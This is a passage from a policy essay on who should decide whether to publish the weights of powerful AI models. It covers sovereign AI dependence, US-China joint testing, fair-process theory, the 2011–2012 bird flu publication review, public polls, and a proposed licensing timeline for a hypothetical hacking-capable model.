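Most governments cannot afford to train a frontier model, so a decision in Washington or Beijing also determines what they can build. Researchers including Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon compiled an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by another of the compilers, the index covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and 50 of the projects are language models. Of the 40 language models with public information about how they were made, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and four do both, so more than half of the 40 depend at least partly on weights published by someone else.

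If China stopped the release of open-weight models, these countries would keep the ones they had downloaded, and nobody could switch them off, but they would not get newer ones. If a government had adapted Qwen to its language and laws, its system would fall behind, and it would have to choose between keeping that system and renting an American model.

American restrictions would also hurt these countries. An article on Just Security argues that shutting down open development in the United States would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Relying on these models has drawbacks even when they are free. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese weights uncritically.

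Countries' interest in independence should count, but it is a better argument for a continuing supply of good general models than for publishing everything. A country that wants an assistant for its schools and courts does not need Harrier's ability to break into networks. A developer could give that country a version without the dangerous skill, if the methods for leaving skills out prove reliable in large models. The countries' strongest complaint is that they bear the consequences whether a model is released or withheld, yet have no say in the decision.

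### Shared testing

No government can check every model that might reach its territory, and some already cooperate. American and British testers jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July. Chan reports that the United States and China made progress in September on a mechanism to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. TC260 wants countries to align their standards through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

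Hedlin thinks the United States would find it easier to agree on safety standards with China if it had frontier open-weight models, because both governments would then be making comparable commitments. If Washington proposed limits that applied only to Chinese models, Beijing could dismiss them as an attempt to cripple its industry. Hedlin therefore suggests that the American government promise to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and that it share methods for making them safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

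The argument about symmetry is persuasive, but building more frontier open models in order to negotiate about them adds risk before any agreement can reduce it. The United States and China could also achieve symmetry through a rule for all models above a certain capability. American companies would have to show that their hosted safeguards work, and Chinese companies would have to show what their weights can do without safeguards.

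Chinese and American interests overlap more on open-weight models than in most arms control, because anyone can turn a published model against the country that released it, while a missile threatens only the other side. China's commerce ministry justified its proposed controls on attack software by citing the danger that non-state groups could get it, which is also the main American worry about misuse. The overlap is weaker for abilities that a state wants for its own spies, since neither government will want to reveal how good its hacking models are.

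An agreement would need a common test that specifies the attacker's budget, the number of attempts and whether the testers remove the model's refusals first. Otherwise each country could report a reassuring result for the same model. 玉渊谭天 points out that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so many institutes and governments could run the test.

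Access before release is the harder problem, because no American company will give unpublished weights to a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse. Each country's own institute could instead test its developers' models and share the results. Cheating would be unusually easy to detect with open weights, because the other side can repeat the test on the same file once the model is public. An institute caught reporting a false result would lose its credibility. That would come too late for the model in question, so the risk of being caught has to be enough to keep the institutes honest. The institutes would also have to keep some results general, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a virus is itself dangerous.

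Finally, both governments would have to agree on what happens when a model fails, and accept that the rule will sometimes stop their own companies. This goes far beyond a mechanism for reporting incidents. A more modest step would be to extend that mechanism to planned releases, with each government telling the other a few weeks before a highly capable model became public. Hospitals and software companies in both countries could then start repairing flaws before the weights arrived, although the notice would not stop the release.

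## What would make a release decision legitimate?

Suppose two governments test Harrier and agree that publishing its weights would probably lead to four more hospital shutdowns a year and prevent nine break-ins at small software companies. They can still disagree about whether to publish, because the test results don't determine how many break-ins are as bad as one shutdown. That is a value judgment, and knowing more about Harrier doesn't give anyone a greater right to make it for everyone else.

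A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. A careful agency can make a legitimate decision to clear a model that later does damage, while a company's decision to publish an untested model lacks legitimacy even if the model turns out to be harmless. Legitimacy matters most when the right answer is uncertain, because people who can't check whether a decision was correct can still check how it was made.

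### Five tests

Whoever decides whether to release Harrier needs lawful authority, meaning a power that a rule granted before the case arose. A developer has this authority, within the limits of the law, because it owns the weights. The Commerce Department's claim to such authority in June 2026 was doubtful.

People who bear the risk need a say while their views can still change the decision. This is hard to arrange for open-weight releases, because those people live all over the world. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, distinguishes people's interests, such as health and security, from their concerns, such as dignity and justice, and wants regulators to respect both. An agency in Washington could estimate a Kenyan hospital's interests from attack statistics, but it would have to ask the people there to learn their concerns.

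The decider should also publish its reasons in enough detail that an outsider can dispute a particular step. It should be independent of anyone who stands to gain from the decision, including rivals who want to keep Harrier off the market.

Finally, people need a way to appeal, and whoever decides must be able to revise the decision when the facts change. An agency can reverse a refusal at any time, but once the weights are published, a successful appeal can establish only that the release was a mistake. It can't undo the release.

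### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential theory of fair process for health care. Insurers and public health services can't pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about who should go without. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what a fair way of deciding would require. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

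- Publicity: the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons explain how the decision serves people's varied needs within reasonable limits on resources, in terms that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and there is a way to resolve the dispute.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

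The relevance condition excludes reasons that only one side could care about. A developer could not justify publishing Harrier by saying it will raise the company's share price, because that gives a patient no reason to accept the risk. It could say that publishing Harrier will help hospitals find flaws, since even people who think other reasons outweigh this one can accept that it is relevant. Subscription income is a harder case, because a developer might keep a harmless model private so that subscriptions can pay for the next one. The public could share that reason, but only if the developer shows the figures.

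Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 partly meets the publicity condition because the company announced and explained the delay. But it did not disclose its safety evaluation findings, and outsiders had no evident way to appeal.

Critics object that a process can meet all four conditions and still produce an unfair result. Two committees could follow them faithfully and reach opposite decisions about Harrier. Daniels and Sabin can reasonably reply that some disagreement is unavoidable when people hold different principles, but that means the process needs outside limits, such as a maximum level of risk that no committee may exceed.

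Critics also ask who judges which reasons are relevant. In practice the committee does, and a committee of engineers might dismiss a nurse's worries about patient records as uninformed. None of the four conditions requires the committee to include the nurse or anyone else affected, so whether affected people have a say has to be a separate test.

The theory also suits decisions about releasing weights less well than decisions about health care. A health service decides for a defined population, whose members share the costs and the savings, while Harrier's release would affect people with no connection to its developer or regulator. Publishing full reasons is also riskier, because a full account of how Harrier breaks into networks would help attackers, whereas an insurer can safely explain in full why it won't fund a drug. Reviewers could publish their reasons and votes but show the technical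 details only to vetted experts, including some whom the objectors choose.

### Six possible deciders

| Body | Lawful authority | Voice for those at risk | Published reasons | Independence | Appeal before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company committee | Yes, as owner | Only by invitation | Voluntary | Weak | Rare |
| Expert panel | Usually advisory | As witnesses | Usually a report | Depends on funding | To the body it advises |
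| Licensing agency | Yes, if a law creates it | Hearings and comments | Yes, if the law requires them | Open to capture | To a court |
| Court | Yes | Mainly the parties | A judgment | Strong | To a higher court |
| Legislature | Yes, the broadest | Voters at home | Debates | Open to lobbying | Limited |
| Citizens' panel | None of its own | Strong within one country | Usually a report | Strong if members are chosen by lot | Depends on who acts on its advice |

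A company's own committee is the fastest option. Its members know the model, and they can decide within days without sharing its secrets. This is good enough for Lark, the model that summarises medical notes, because outsiders bear so little risk. For Harrier, the committee would be imposing a danger on outsiders while judging a product that funds its members' salaries. Companies have done little to find out what risk outsiders would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider zero for how it set its risk tolerance, and found no evidence that it had asked the public what risk was acceptable.

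An independent panel of experts can understand the tests, keep secrets and finish in weeks. But knowing about hacking doesn't qualify them to decide how much danger other people should accept, and experts disagree about that too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that AI experts are split over whether to ban future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The choice of members can therefore determine the advice. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, those who wanted to give AI safety research higher priority were also more likely to support reviewing research before publication.

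A licensing agency could have clear legal powers, permanent staff and standards published in advance. It would also review many models, so it could treat similar ones alike. The usual objection is capture, since the agency would depend on developers for information and its staff might hope to work for them later. Industry already dominates rule-making in several areas of American regulation, and public-interest groups take no part in many proceedings. Officials would also be blamed more for clearing a model that shut down hospitals than for refusing one that could have prevented attacks, because the second mistake is harder to notice. Capture could lead the agency to favour established companies, and fear of blame could lead it to refuse any model that can't be recalled after release. Both would hurt open-weight developers. The current federal review is a poor template for such an agency,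 because the administration has kept its terms secret.

A judge has no stake in the release, hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can examine. But the legal scholar Bernstein (2025) explains that American courts mostly check whether an agency has stayed within the law, and only when someone with a specific interest brings a live dispute. A hospital that Harrier might harm next year could struggle to show such an interest today. If the court acts only on a government request, the hospital also depends on officials to bring the case. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also limit when a judge could stop a model, requiring an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

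Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk a country should accept, but they are badly placed to judge individual models, which appear faster than legislators can pass laws. Elections also give voters little control over such decisions. Staszewski (2012) argues that voters do not hold officials to account for specific policies. A voter who dislikes a senator's choice about Harrier may still vote for that senator because of taxes. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) shows that even effective accountability can do harm when voters lack information. Voters may reward a bad decision because it looks good, such as a ban on Lark that makes a legislator appear tough on AI. Legislators also hear most from people with money at stake. Anthropic circulated its own AI bill, and the leak of that bill put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked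 AI bill sparks backlash*).

In a citizens' panel, people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Research summarised in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) finds that such panels deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate through framing. This makes them well suited to considering how much weight to give different people's safety. According to DemNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, organisers around the world have run over 1,000 of these processes, but they are slow, expensive and hard to scale, so they are poorly suited to deciding about a model in a few weeks. A national panel also leaves out foreigners. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out options for including people from many countries, though nobody would be obliged to follow their advice.

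Since no single body passes every test, it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature can create the powers and set the maximum risk, with advice from a citizens' panel. An agency can apply that limit to each model with the help of independent testers, and a court can check the agency.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 America's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to advise on two scientific papers that, like model weights, nobody could take back after publication. The government had created the board after someone mailed anthrax spores to public figures in 2001. Its members were experts in biology, medicine, security and law. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, managed it. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* gives a detailed account of the case.

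H5N1 bird flu can kill people but does not spread easily between them. With NIH money, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The experts who recommended such research in 2006 paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly discussed misuse. Concerns arose in September 2011, when Fouchier presented the results at a conference. On 12 October, board members began to receive the manuscripts, with instructions to destroy them after the review.

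The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a member who disliked redaction in principle, supported it because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Another member, Michael Osterholm, kept reminding the others that publication could not be undone.

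The government accepted this advice in December, but export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. The plan also endangered an international agreement on sharing flu samples. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as Americans keeping information from them. At a closed World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised.

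NIH asked the board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March, members read the revised papers, questioned the authors and heard from health and security experts. Redaction was effectively no longer an option, so they had to choose between publishing each paper and suppressing it. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

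The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, and feared that withholding the data would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone misuse the research, and that the benefits would take longer. The board also wanted Fouchier to leave out some further findings he had described to it, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The board's advice was not binding, and both papers appeared within three months.

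The new information partly justified the change of mind, because a virus that spreads without killing is less alarming. But David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saw nothing in the new data suggesting the virus was less dangerous, and felt he had too little time to assess them. Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided and favoured publication, which the board's director at NIH disputed. NIH had also paid for the experiments, ran the board and funded research by some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a board member, admitted that the risk of opposing his funder had occurred to him, though he says he followed his conscience. Outsiders can't check whether he did, so reviewers' funding should come from somewhere else.

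Many of those involved concluded that the review had come too late. In 2007, the board had recommended earlier checks, but scientists resisted the extra work. On the first day of the March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, pointed out that the policy did not require reviewers without a stake in the research. An early check on an AI model would come while the developer could still filter the training data.

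The case also shows that a compromise has to be workable before a board recommends it. Several members still preferred controlled access in March, but nobody had built a system for it. AI reviewers are better placed because developers already know how to host a model or limit access to vetted partners. Reviewers should also copy the board's practice of publishing the votes and the minority's reasons, which let outsiders see where the members disagreed.

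### What the public has been asked

Only one survey appears to have directly measured public opinion on open release. In AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, a YouGov online survey of 1,118 American voters in September 2023, 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it and 30% took neither side. AIPI, a think tank that favours caution, simplified the question because it expected few people to know what a model's weights are. The poll is now weak evidence because its question covered powerful models as a class and it predates all the open models that cause the most concern today.

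In a June 2024 AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in China, but respondents may have been thinking of sales.

Other surveys asked about AI in general. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of 1,690 adults would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. That question is easy to agree with because it doesn't say how large the risk is or what people would lose if the system were blocked. Respondents were less sure who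 should have the final say when the government and companies disagree about safety, with 49% choosing the government, 16% choosing the companies, and 35% unsure.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports a February survey of 1,976 adults, most of whom were willing to let companies set limits. But the survey was about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, in which it was the company that wanted limits. The results are consistent if people want anyone who sees a serious danger, whether a company or the government, to be able to stop it.

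Most polls record first reactions, but the 1,202 adults surveyed for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) read background information and arguments for and against each policy before giving their final answers. One proposal would require AI programs used for important decisions, such as loans and hiring, to pass tests before general use. It was favoured by 79%, although 60% had found convincing the argument that the government should intervene only after clear evidence of a problem. The proposal concerned how organisations use AI, and the answers could be different for published weights.

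People also want some influence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that, in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide the future of AI development instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll came from a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues, so few of them would probably respond to a technical consultation. Inviting randomly chosen people would reach more of them.

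Organisers in French-speaking Switzerland have held a citizens' assembly on AI in general. They started from 7,000 random addresses, according to the EPFL AI Center, whose *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 citizens chosen by lot took part in November 2025 and made 20 proposals.

Discussions of openness itself have mostly involved specialists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) came out of a meeting that included people from Meta, Nvidia, Mozilla, universities and the US AI Safety Institute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop for leaders from several sectors, and argues that definitions of openness help determine who sets the agenda and so are "not neutral technical classifications". If so, it matters that the people who would bear the risk were largely missing from these meetings. Nobody appears to have asked a randomly chosen panel whether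 a developer should publish a particular model's weights.

### A procedure for Harrier

Suppose a legislature has created a licensing agency and, after hearing from a citizens' panel, has set the maximum risk that a release may add. Harrier's developer notifies the agency as soon as Harrier develops strong hacking skills in training. When the developer wants to publish the weights, it files a release memorandum and gives the agency's testers a copy of Harrier that they may retrain.

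Commey lists what such a memorandum should contain:

- the period over which the developer has estimated the effects
- the groups that the release would affect
- each group's chance of having the capability if the weights stay private, and if they become public
- the evidence for how well each group can turn access into attacks or protection
- the events that would reopen the decision

For a period of one year, the entry on access might look like this:

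| Group | Chance of access if the weights stay private | Chance if the developer publishes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies and organised criminals | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
| Hospitals and other defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Amateur extortionists | 5% | 100% | 95 points |

The first two rows follow from Commey's illustrative rates for finding substitutes, and the 5% is invented. All three ignore the cost of hardware. The next item in the memorandum, on what each group can do with access, may matter more. If only one hospital in ten could act on Harrier's findings within the year, the 50-point gain in access would produce about five points of protection.

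The developer has an interest in making these numbers look good, so the testers should recalculate the ones that most affect the result. The memorandum should also say which test result would have led the developer to withhold the weights.

The agency publishes a summary and keeps the details of possible attacks for vetted experts. Anyone the decision could harm or help may object, including foreign hospitals, and researchers who would lose out if the agency refused. Rivals may also object but must declare their interest. A public advocate, independent of the agency, speaks for people who have never heard of Harrier.

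| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files, and the agency publishes the summary |
| 14 | The period for objections ends |
| 20 | The testers report, and the agency publishes a provisional decision with its reasons and any dissent |
| 27 | A separate panel finishes hearing appeals from the developer and objectors |
| 30 | The agency clears the weights or asks a court to block them |
| 60 | The court rules, and the weights stay private until then |

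Two weeks is a short time for a hospital association to prepare an objection, which is another reason for early notice. The developer may publish if the agency misses day 30, so the legislature has to pay for enough testers.

Suppose the court blocks the release, and vetted defenders get access to Harrier in the meantime. Commey would review the decision if comparable foreign weights appeared, the cost of running models fell significantly, people removed the safeguards, or defenders failed to put promised protections in place. Comparable foreign weights would weaken the case for withholding Harrier, while lower costs would strengthen it by putting the model within reach of more attackers. If software companies had not repaired the flaws, the agency would have to consider whether more time would help. The refusal should also expire after six months unless the agency gives new reasons for it,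 since otherwise a cautious official could leave it in place indefinitely.

If the agency clears Harrier instead, the same events can still trigger a review, but the review can achieve much less. Suppose a hospital proves three months later that the testers made a serious mistake. The agency can block the next version and warn defenders, but it can't delete the gang's copy. The other organisations on Commey's list can't delete it either, but they can still help. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and limit their use, and security groups can pay for patches.

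Objectors therefore need their appeal heard before the weights are public, while a developer can still benefit from an appeal after a refusal. Delaying release for an appeal favours caution but makes people who need Harrier wait, so the deadlines must be short and bind the agency and the court as well as the objectors.
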